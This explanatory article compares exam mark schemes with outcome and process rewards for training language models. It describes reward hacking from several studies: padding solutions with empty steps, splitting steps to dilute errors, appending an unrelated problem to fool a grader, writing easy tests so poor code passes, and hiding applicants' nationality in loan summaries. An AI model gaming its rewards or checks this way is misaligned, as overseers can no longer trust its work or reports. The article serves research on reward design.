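# Scoring reasoning steps or final answers: what exam marking shows about rewards for AI models

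## How exams and AI training score a worked solution

A mathematics examiner can score a solution by its final answer, its working, or both. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face the same choice. To improve a model's reasoning, they have it write solutions to many problems, give each solution a score (the reward), and adjust the model to make high-scoring solutions more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning steps.

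An exam candidate can pick up marks without knowing the mathematics, and a model in training can likewise raise its reward without reasoning any better. Examiners have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have, and much of what they know concerns whether to score steps or answers.

### How examiners mark working

A constructed-response question is a test question whose answer the candidate must write out instead of choosing from a list. Livingston (2009), in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, explains why testing organisations use them. Multiple-choice questions let an exam sample a subject broadly, and a machine can score them with no room for differences of opinion, but many of the skills that schools teach are too complex for that format. Markers grade constructed responses using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points. Exam boards call it a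 mark scheme. Partial credit is the points given for a response that is partly right.

Mathematics mark schemes in England award different types of marks. AQA is one of the boards that set the GCSE, the exam most pupils there take at 16, and its *Notes and guidance* (2024) for teachers of a companion course describes the types. A method mark is for a correct method that could lead to the right answer, and an accuracy mark is for the correct result of such a method. Independent marks can be given for stating a fact, for example. One of AQA's three-mark examples reduces to solving 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7). A candidate who writes 16d − 5 instead of 16d − 6, and so gets −30 instead of −29, keeps both method marks and loses only the accuracy mark.

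Follow-through credit is even more generous. It gives marks for later results that are wrong only because an earlier one was. In another AQA example, the candidate has to write down one matrix and multiply it by a second. A candidate who writes down the wrong matrix but multiplies it correctly loses the mark for the matrix but still earns the mark for the product. Examiners may give this credit only where the mark scheme provides for it.

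In practice, method marks in GCSE maths mostly help candidates whose answer is wrong. As a general rule, AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) gives full marks for a correct response unless the question asks for working. In the example above, a candidate who wrote only −29 would get all three marks, but would get none if the question had included the words "You must show your working". If an examiner suspects that a wrong method produced a right answer but cannot be sure, the candidate gets the benefit of the doubt. Examiners also credit valid methods that the scheme does not list. OCR, another English board, tells examiners in its *Clarification to mark schemes for GCSE Mathematics* (2025) to give equivalent marks for equivalent work as far as possible.

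Mark schemes of this sort are analytic, meaning that the marker checks for separate features, often with a yes or no for each. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005), the handbook of the American testing organisation ETS, contrasts analytic scoring with holistic scoring, where the marker judges the response as a whole and places it on a scale of, typically, four to ten levels. It also describes a hybrid, core scoring, in which a response must have certain essential features to reach a critical score and can then earn extra points for others.

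Reliability is how far scores would stay the same with another marker, question or occasion. Baldwin and colleagues note that using more markers reduces the effect of differences between markers, and using more questions reduces the effect of which questions were set, but neither can replace the other. McClellan (2010) adds in *Constructed-Response Scoring* that an inconsistent measurement cannot support a decision about anyone.

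Validity is how well scores support the conclusions drawn from them, and a very reliable score can lack it. A machine that compares final answers with a key will give the same answer the same mark every time. Whether that mark shows that a candidate can solve quadratic equations depends on how else the candidate could have got the answer. Rubrics for working can also be reliable without being valid. Baldwin and colleagues warn that an essay rubric requiring a certain number of examples is easy for markers to follow but measures the number of examples instead of the thinking.

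### How AI developers reward working

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, randomly samples several solutions to the same problem. A scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the solutions that scored well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an influential version. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Solutions above the average became more likely and those below it less likely. This kind of training therefore depends on the relative spacing of rewards among solutions to the same problem, not on their absolute size.

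For mathematics, DeepSeek used an outcome reward, based on a rule that compared the solution's final answer with the known one. It also rewarded responses that followed the required format. The company chose not to use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models in training exploit them.

If the solutions in a group are all wrong or all right, an outcome reward gives each one the same score as the group average, so the policy learns nothing from them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the chance of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the probability that the policy solves the problem and G is the number of solutions in the group. With 16 solutions and a problem that the policy solves one time in a hundred, the chance is about 85%.

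A process reward usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that developers train to score each step of a written solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. A valid step in an approach that is unlikely to work should get a high score for correctness and a low one for its chance of success.

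Developers write rubrics for models too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual reward formula as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, where s_k is the response's score on criterion k and w_k is that criterion's weight. A judge, meaning a language model that applies a rubric or checks a solution, often provides the criterion scores. Apart from the marks that depend on one another, a GCSE mark scheme is a rubric reward in which every mark has a weight of one.

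Reward hacking, or gaming, is raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to compression. Any practical score gives many different responses the same value, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and training then drifts toward whichever is easier to produce. An examiner would call this a failure of validity. High reliability does not fix it and may make it worse, since a scorer that makes the same mistake every time gives the model a consistent error to exploit.

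### One question, four scripts

Suppose an examiner or an AI developer asks for the longer side of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. If one side is x, the other is 10 − x, so x(10 − x) = 24. That rearranges to x² − 10x + 24 = 0, or (x − 4)(x − 6) = 0. The roots are 4 and 6, so the longer side is 6.

Suppose the question tells candidates to show their working and carries four marks: one for the equation, one for a valid method of solving it, one for both roots and one for choosing 6. A candidate can earn the mark for 6 without earning the others. The examiner has four scripts to mark, which could be from four candidates or be four samples from one policy.

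- The full derivation sets out the working above, in four lines, and answers 6.
- The sign slip starts with x(10 − x) = 24, turns it into x² − 10x − 24 = 0, factorises that correctly as (x − 12)(x + 2) = 0, and answers 12.
- The bare trial consists of one line: 6 × 4 = 24, so 6.
- The empty prose has three fluent sentences about the importance of relating the sides of a rectangle to its perimeter and area, and of proceeding step by step. It makes no mathematical claim and gives no number.

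The solution with the sign slip earns two of the four marks, because its equation was right and its method was valid for the quadratic it had reached. It would earn a third with follow-through on the roots. The bare trial earns one mark. It is an unsupported correct answer, meaning that the final answer is right but the written reasoning does not establish it. 8 × 3 is also 24, and the written line does not mention the perimeter.

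The table also includes answer-only marking, the same four marks without the instruction to show working, and a scorer that only looks for errors, giving a script 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise.

| Script | Answer only (out of 1) | Four marks, working required | Four marks, working not required | Errors only (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sign slip | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
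| Bare trial | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Empty prose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full derivation scores highest, or ties for highest, in every column, but the ranking of the other answers varies between columns. The answer with the sign slip scores higher than the bare trial only when the question requires working. An examiner gives the empty prose no marks, but the errors-only scorer gives it the same score as the full derivation and a higher score than a script with half the mathematics right.

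If these four scripts were a training group, DeepSeek's formula would turn the differences between their marks into adjustments to the policy. In the order of the table, answer-only marking gives +1, −1, +1 and −1. The four-mark scheme with working required gives about +1.5, +0.2, −0.5 and −1.2, so the script with the sign slip becomes slightly more likely and the bare trial less likely. The errors-only scorer gives about +0.6, −1.7, +0.6 and +0.6, so training discourages only the script whose author attempted the algebra and made a slip.

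### From step scores to one reward

A PRM scores each step separately, so a developer who wants to rank whole solutions must choose a rule for combining the step scores into one number. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared two such rules on 500 school-level word problems with 32 candidate solutions each, using the same PRM scores for both. Choosing the solution with the highest product of step scores and choosing the one with the highest geometric mean led to different solutions on 121 problems. Both rules selected solutions with correct final answers on 447 problems, so comparing final-answer accuracy alone would have shown no difference.

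The common rules combine step scores r₁ to rₙ into a single score. The sum adds them up, and the mean divides that sum by n. The minimum keeps only the lowest score, and the last-step rule keeps only rₙ. A gated rule gives step credit only if the final answer is right, and zero otherwise. For example, suppose the errors-only scorer gives each line 1 unless it finds a mistake in the step from the previous line, in which case it gives 0. The full derivation then scores 1, 1, 1, 1, the sign slip 1, 0, 1, 1, the bare trial a single 1, and the empty prose 1, 1, 1.

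| Rule | Full derivation | Sign slip | Bare trial | Empty prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, if the answer is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores is standard in reinforcement learning, but it rewards length. Two more empty sentences would raise the empty prose's total to 5, above that of the full derivation. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the minimum instead, because the possible total grows with the number of steps. The mean removes the bonus for length, but a solution can dilute its errors by splitting its correct steps. Splitting the three correct lines of the solution with the sign slip into six would raise its mean from 0.75 to 0.86. Policies did learn to do this in the training runs of *ScalePRM* (2025).

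The argument for using the minimum is that a proof is only as good as its weakest line. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses it by default for that reason, although the mean did slightly better in its tests. The drawback is that a script with one bad line scores the same as a script with only bad lines. Multiplying the scores follows similar logic, but when scores are below 1, each extra line lowers the result. Four lines at 0.9 each come to 0.66, while a single line at 0.9 stays at 0.9, so the bare trial would score higher than the full derivation. Adding scores can have the same effect. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a step is the logarithm of its probability of being correct, and adding logarithms ranks solutions exactly as multiplying the probabilities does.

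The last-step rule gives all four scripts in the table a 1 because the scores there measure correctness. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the product or minimum suits such scores, while the last step suits scores that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. A good PRM that estimates this chance would score the script with the sign slip near zero from its second line onward. But a developer who uses only the last score is effectively using the PRM to score outcomes, as *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) acknowledges.

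Gated rules differ in how much credit they give a right answer with poor working. In *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026), a judge rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong answer gets 0, and a right one gets 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), where p is the rating. The full derivation would get 1.0, and the bare trial would get 0.7 even at the lowest rating. *HaPRL* (2026), which studies models that search for visual evidence, multiplies the answer score by the process score, so a right answer with a process score near zero gets almost nothing. Both designs reverse the GCSE default, in which examiners use the working mainly to give marks to candidates whose answers are wrong. Gated rewards use it only to rank solutions whose answers are right, so the solution with the sign slip, which gets two marks out of four in the exam, gets 0.

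## The case for scoring the steps

The case for scoring steps starts from the reason examiners require working, which is that a lucky answer, like the bare trial above, should earn less than sound work with a small mistake. This matters because examiners want to know how a candidate would do on other questions. For example, if the area of the rectangle were 23 instead of 24, its sides would be 5 + √2 and 5 − √2. A candidate who set up the equation could still find them, but one who tried pairs of whole numbers could not.

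Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a similar argument about AI in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay for the research organisation Ought (2022). In their terms, a developer who supervises process judges whether each piece of the work is the right thing to do, without needing to see the result. Engineers often judge their own work this way. The engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope expected it to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

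Ought gave two reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. Some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, produce no results in time to train on. When there are results, developers can often measure only whether they seem good. A capable enough system might find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work, and outcome supervision would reward it for that. Ought was less sure that developers would choose process. Training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already displaced more structured ones.

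The idea is older than the essay. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the writer Holden Karnofsky also discussed it and said he got it mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They trained one version of the model only on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions that people had written. They then measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found at least one wrong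 step.

The two versions had nearly the same final-answer error, at 23.5% for the one trained on outcomes and 22.3% for the one trained on human working. Their trace errors, the share of right answers that came with faulty working, were 19.8% and 11.4%. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

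The trace errors are rough averages. They were 7.9% and 4.8% counting only the mistakes that both annotators saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% counting those that either saw. Uesato and colleagues also took the version that had imitated human working and trained it further with rewards. Rewards for good steps, from a PRM trained on human step labels, brought final-answer error down to 12.9% and trace error to 3.8%. Rewards from a model trained only on whether solutions reached the right answer worked just as well, giving 12.7% and 3.4%. This second model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the right-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer.

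They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, since bad steps in mathematics seldom lead to good answers. Their results suggest that rewarding right answers directly lets bad working go unpenalised, but don't suggest that people have to label the steps.

In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for step labels. They used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. For each test problem, a model wrote many solutions and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer more often than the one trained on final answers, and did so for 78% of a representative set of problems.

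The gap between the two grew with the number of solutions to choose from. One would expect this if step scores are harder to game, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad solution that happens to score well. However, this comparison used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions. A policy in training has many more chances to find a reward model's errors. OpenAI called the result a negative alignment tax, meaning that a safer method had improved performance instead of reducing it, and added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

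### Approving an action before its result is known

An AI agent that acts over several steps can game its reward by using an early step to make a later one easier to pass, which isn't possible in a written solution. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method to prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects from all later steps. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the action seems likely to be later. An action that sets up a later reward therefore earns nothing for doing so unless the overseer foresaw the benefit.

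The researchers tried this in three simple environments where the agent could earn more reward by cheating. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

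In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions. The third environment was a grid game in which an agent could score twice by blocking a camera. Only the agent with ordinary training did so.

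Ordinary training failed in the two language-model environments even though it used the same step scores as MONA. MONA protected against gaming by giving each action credit only for its own score, instead of adding up the scores of everything that followed. The protection also depended on an overseer who did not look at results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the hidden signals came back. PRMs that estimate a solution's chance of reaching the right answer may have the same weakness, since developers often train them on how solutions turned out.

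MONA does not prevent a single action from earning undeserved reward, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. It may also reduce performance. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves at first looked like a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues thought the AI systems of early 2025 posed too little risk to justify this loss of performance, and did not recommend MONA for them.

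### What answer-only scoring lets through

The main evidence for scoring steps is how often right answers come without working that supports them. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured this in recent models and called it solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its answer is right but, at an essential step, it uses a shortcut in place of the ability that the question tests. They apply three tests:

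- Does the shortcut replace a step that the question is meant to examine, and not just an incidental calculation?
- Does it bypass the ability in question? A legitimate method that differs from the model answer does not count as a hack.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can pass these tests in one solution and fail them in another. One model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped, without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%) to rule them out. In a similar question, a model turned the data into an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the salt. It then tried iron, checked it against every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues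 counted the first solution as a hack and the second as clean.

They describe five types of shortcut and a residual category. The table gives each one's share of the shortcuts found in each subject.

| Shortcut | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
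| Pattern guessing | Generalises from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a likely answer and works backwards to check it | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, solves an easier problem instead | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are approximate. When an earlier version of the detector and a human expert both found a shortcut in a solution, their categories matched only 48% of the time.

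In the main sample, eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. A panel of three language models judged each solution and found shortcuts in 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 2.2% in a separate sample of textbook problems. Weaker models account for part of this rise. With only the strongest model from each family included, the rates were 2.2% for textbook problems, 16.1% for contest problems and 26.3% for Humanity's Last Exam.

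Those rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, which answer-only scoring would not have rewarded. The share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers included for comparison. Gemini's figure may be slightly low because Gemini was one of the three judges and could not judge its own solutions. The other two judges both had to find a shortcut for it to count, whereas for most models two out of three were enough.

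Excluding right answers that used a shortcut changes which model comes first. GPT-5.5 had the most right answers overall, at 48.1%, followed by Kimi K3 at 46.9%. Without the shortcut answers, Kimi K3 led with 41.7% and GPT-5.5 had 38.0%.

Weaker models took more shortcuts, but stronger models' shortcuts led to right answers more often. GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a right answer only 7% of the time. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that about 43% of its shortcut solutions were right, compared with 42% of its other solutions. The shortcut solutions may have been for different problems than the others. Still, if a model succeeds as often by guessing as by deriving the answer, an outcome reward does not favor deriving it.

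All these figures depend on the accuracy of the panel of judges. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them on about 75%. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the true rates must be higher than the ones they report, but with these error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of solutions take a shortcut. If the same error rates held for the two harder sets, the true rates would be about 46% for Humanity's Last Exam, where the panel would have undercounted shortcuts, and about 26% for the contest problems, where it would have slightly overcounted them.

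The error rates must vary, because if the panel had wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions everywhere, it would have flagged more than 2.2% of the textbook ones. The rise with difficulty is probably real, since these errors are too small to explain it. The low rates for individual models are less certain and could be too high or too low.

The researchers also tried telling models not to take shortcuts. They wrote four versions of the instruction, each of which let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously, and tested them on hard problems with three of the models. The strictest version made the model name its method before starting and label each key step as derived or guessed. With this instruction:

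- the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%
- the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%
- the share of right answers without a shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%
- abstentions rose from none to 22.5%.

So the models' accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from sound solutions. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they had guessed, banning the shortcuts would have raised the share of sound solutions. That happened on contest mathematics, where one version of the instruction raised the share from 51.9% to 56.2%, but on the hardest problems the models mostly gave up.

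It is unclear how much sound work a strict instruction suppresses, because the paper gives two sets of results for mathematics alone. In its introduction, the share of sound right answers falls from 41.2% to 35.2%, but in its appendix it falls only from 41.8% to 40.6%. Across the three subjects, a milder instruction, which allowed enumeration where that was the proper method, reduced shortcuts to 12.6% without lowering the share of sound right answers, which was 35.1%.

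### What outcome reward teaches

Ren and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts because of outcome reward, under which guessing and checking always beats giving up. They did not train a model to test this, but an earlier experiment compared models trained with and without outcome reward. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Human annotators then found six patterns in the faulty reasoning behind some of those right answers.

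Some were ordinary lapses, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Others were coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, which does give 1/4. The researchers were most interested in the Miracle Step, where the right expression appears without derivation after confused or failed work. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explanation. It checked that pair only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

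To see where such answers came from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other kinds of faulty reasoning. Memorisation is one likely source of such answers.

Mang and colleagues repeated the training with a rubric reward instead of the outcome reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a smaller model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. They tested both trained models on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, allowing 1,024 attempts at each. The model trained on outcomes produced at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained on rubrics. Counting only final answers, the share also rose, from 57.9% to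 83.9%. Across all four test sets, the number of Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. The number of solutions with an error that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers put down to the model writing out more of its working.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding the working can reduce unsupported correct answers, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the scores that trained the reward model and judged whether the final solutions were sound. Human checks found that its judgements were not biased towards the rubric-trained policy. However, the researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of using rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model.

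The rubrics probably mattered, because checking each step for errors does not reliably catch shortcuts. A numerical search can be a shortcut even when every step is correct. When Ren and colleagues gave an ordinary step checker a mix of right answers, it passed 15% of those with shortcuts and flagged 53% of those without them for minor slips. To catch a shortcut, a scorer has to know what the question requires, which an examiner learns from the mark scheme.

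Flawed solutions are also common during training, where they have some use. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model to examine solutions with right answers from several policies, and found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. Penalising the flawed solutions produced a better final policy but slowed early progress, because a weak policy often reaches its first right answers through bad reasoning, just as pupils learn from guesses that turn out to be right.

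Outcome reward can also weaken the link between a model's working and its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. In 19 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. In a second test, another model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without seeing the question. In 17 tasks, the reasoning became less sufficient on its own.

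Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar or better accuracy. The reasoning became reliably more useful only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. So the model often didn't reach its answer through the reasoning it wrote, and a developer who read that reasoning to check for shortcuts could be misled.

The developer may not notice any of this from the training results. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a checker sometimes accepts wrong responses, developers generally can't detect those errors from what they observe during outcome training, and that correcting them requires extra information, such as an audit of some responses.

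Such errors can be common in programming, where the answer check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong program. A wrong program that passes weak tests once will pass them every time, so training can keep rewarding it.

### When a right answer is enough

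Someone who asks a model for an answer may not care how it got there. Uesato and colleagues accept this and recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete test of the result exists. One shortcut that Ren and colleagues describe seems to be such a case. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied sets of six until one matched.

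Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a whole number can be split into primes in only one way, so once the product matches, the six primes are proved correct. The check in the thallium solution did not rule out other salts, so a chemist could not have relied on it. A process reward should penalise the thallium solution, but there is much less reason to penalise the search for primes.

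The counterargument is that training, like an exam, is about problems the model has not yet seen. Searching for an answer requires an easy way to recognise the right one, and many problems have none. In physics, for example, models often guessed a formula and were usually wrong. Among the three models in the instruction experiment, only 5.2% of right answers in physics came from shortcuts. If outcome reward teaches a model to search, that habit may not help it with such problems.

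Question setters can also make answers harder to guess. Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to guess. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained on such questions, warns that a model could reach the correct letter through completely illogical reasoning. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a hard physics test whose answers are formulas, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than formulas, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

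Changing the answer format helps less when a model can produce the answer without any reasoning. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without working, it did about as well on a test whose answers include expressions and functions as on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

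## The case for scoring only the final answer

Developers who score only the final answer accept that some right answers will come from bad working. They think scoring the steps is worse, because a step grader is easier for a model in training to fool than an answer key. A wrong answer scores 0 against a key, however careful the solution sounds. In the rectangle example, answer-only marking gave the empty prose 0, while the errors-only scorer gave it full marks.

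Developers also have fewer decisions to make with an answer key. They don't have to define where one step ends and the next begins, or anticipate every valid method. GCSE examiners, who mark students' working, have to decide how many marks to give a method the mark scheme doesn't list. With an answer key, an unexpected method earns full credit if it reaches the right answer.

### Why DeepSeek rejected PRMs

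DeepSeek explained its decision in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* about approaches that had failed. It wrote that in general reasoning a single step is hard to define, and that an intermediate step is hard to check because models may label steps badly and people cannot label enough of them. *ScalePRM* notes that the 800,000 human labels OpenAI collected covered only about 12,000 problems. DeepSeek also wrote that using a PRM in training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the process.

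DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) good at ranking finished solutions and useful for guiding a search, which fits OpenAI's results. But it judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computing in large-scale training. The appendix gives no measurements, and DeepSeek added that its failures did not show that PRMs cannot work.

DeepSeek also wanted to leave the model free to find its own methods. Developers usually start by training a model to imitate human-written solutions. DeepSeek suspected that this limits what the model can discover, partly because people often leave their checking and second thoughts out of those solutions. For a model called R1-Zero, it skipped this stage and went straight to rewarding answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human entrants. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work,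 reconsider steps and try alternatives, although the reward covered only the answer and the format.

One comparison within the project fits DeepSeek's suspicion. An intermediate model trained on thousands of examples of more conversational, human-style reasoning scored only 59.0% on the same test. DeepSeek attributed this to the small number of examples, and further training brought the final R1 model to 79.8%. The argument is mainly against training models to imitate human reasoning, because a PRM could in principle reward a new method if it correctly classified the steps as sound.

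With this freedom, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore scored the working a little too, by adding a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered performance.

### What training on answers has achieved

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a program can check the result. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts them with chatbot text, where the reward has to reflect people's preferences. R1 outperformed about 96% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. It also solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME. Because that exam took place after its training, R1 is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, as the model with the Miracle Steps may have done.

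Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes DeepSeek's R1 as "quite influential" among AI researchers. Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) write in *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* that training on checkable answers has substantially improved models' mathematical reasoning, and that most such training still scores only the outcome.

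This record shows that outcome reward can improve a model a great deal, but DeepSeek published no matching run with a PRM, so it doesn't establish whether process reward would have done worse. The evidence on that point comes from smaller experiments in which researchers trained policies on PRM scores.

### Padding, splitting and merging steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on the MATH dataset. With an outcome reward alone, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a PRM's score for every step to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and later fell further.

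The policy had learned to pad its solutions. Asked to find the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" as separate steps, without doing any of these things. The PRM gave each of them at least 0.96. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which still added to the total. The whole solution scored about 146. A right answer was worth 5 in the researchers' main experiments, so the policy got far more reward from padding than from solving the problem.

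This exploit depends on adding up the step scores, which rewards length. Gao and colleagues removed the incentive by capping the scores and subtracting the next step's score from each step's score, so that the total cancels down to the score of the first step. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point better than with the outcome reward alone, though the combination also helped nearly all the other models they tried.

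Policies can exploit other combining rules in other ways. The PRMs in *ScalePRM* are language models that write a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. In one set of runs, the policy's reward was that verdict alone. The policy would attempt the problem, fail, and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the added problem and passed the solution. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The last-step rule has the same weakness, since one judgement at the end determines the score for the whole solution. *ScalePRM* prevented the trick by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

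In another run, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later. If each version had one wrong step, the extra steps would add only about 0.01 to the reward. But when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, the policy can learn only from such small differences.

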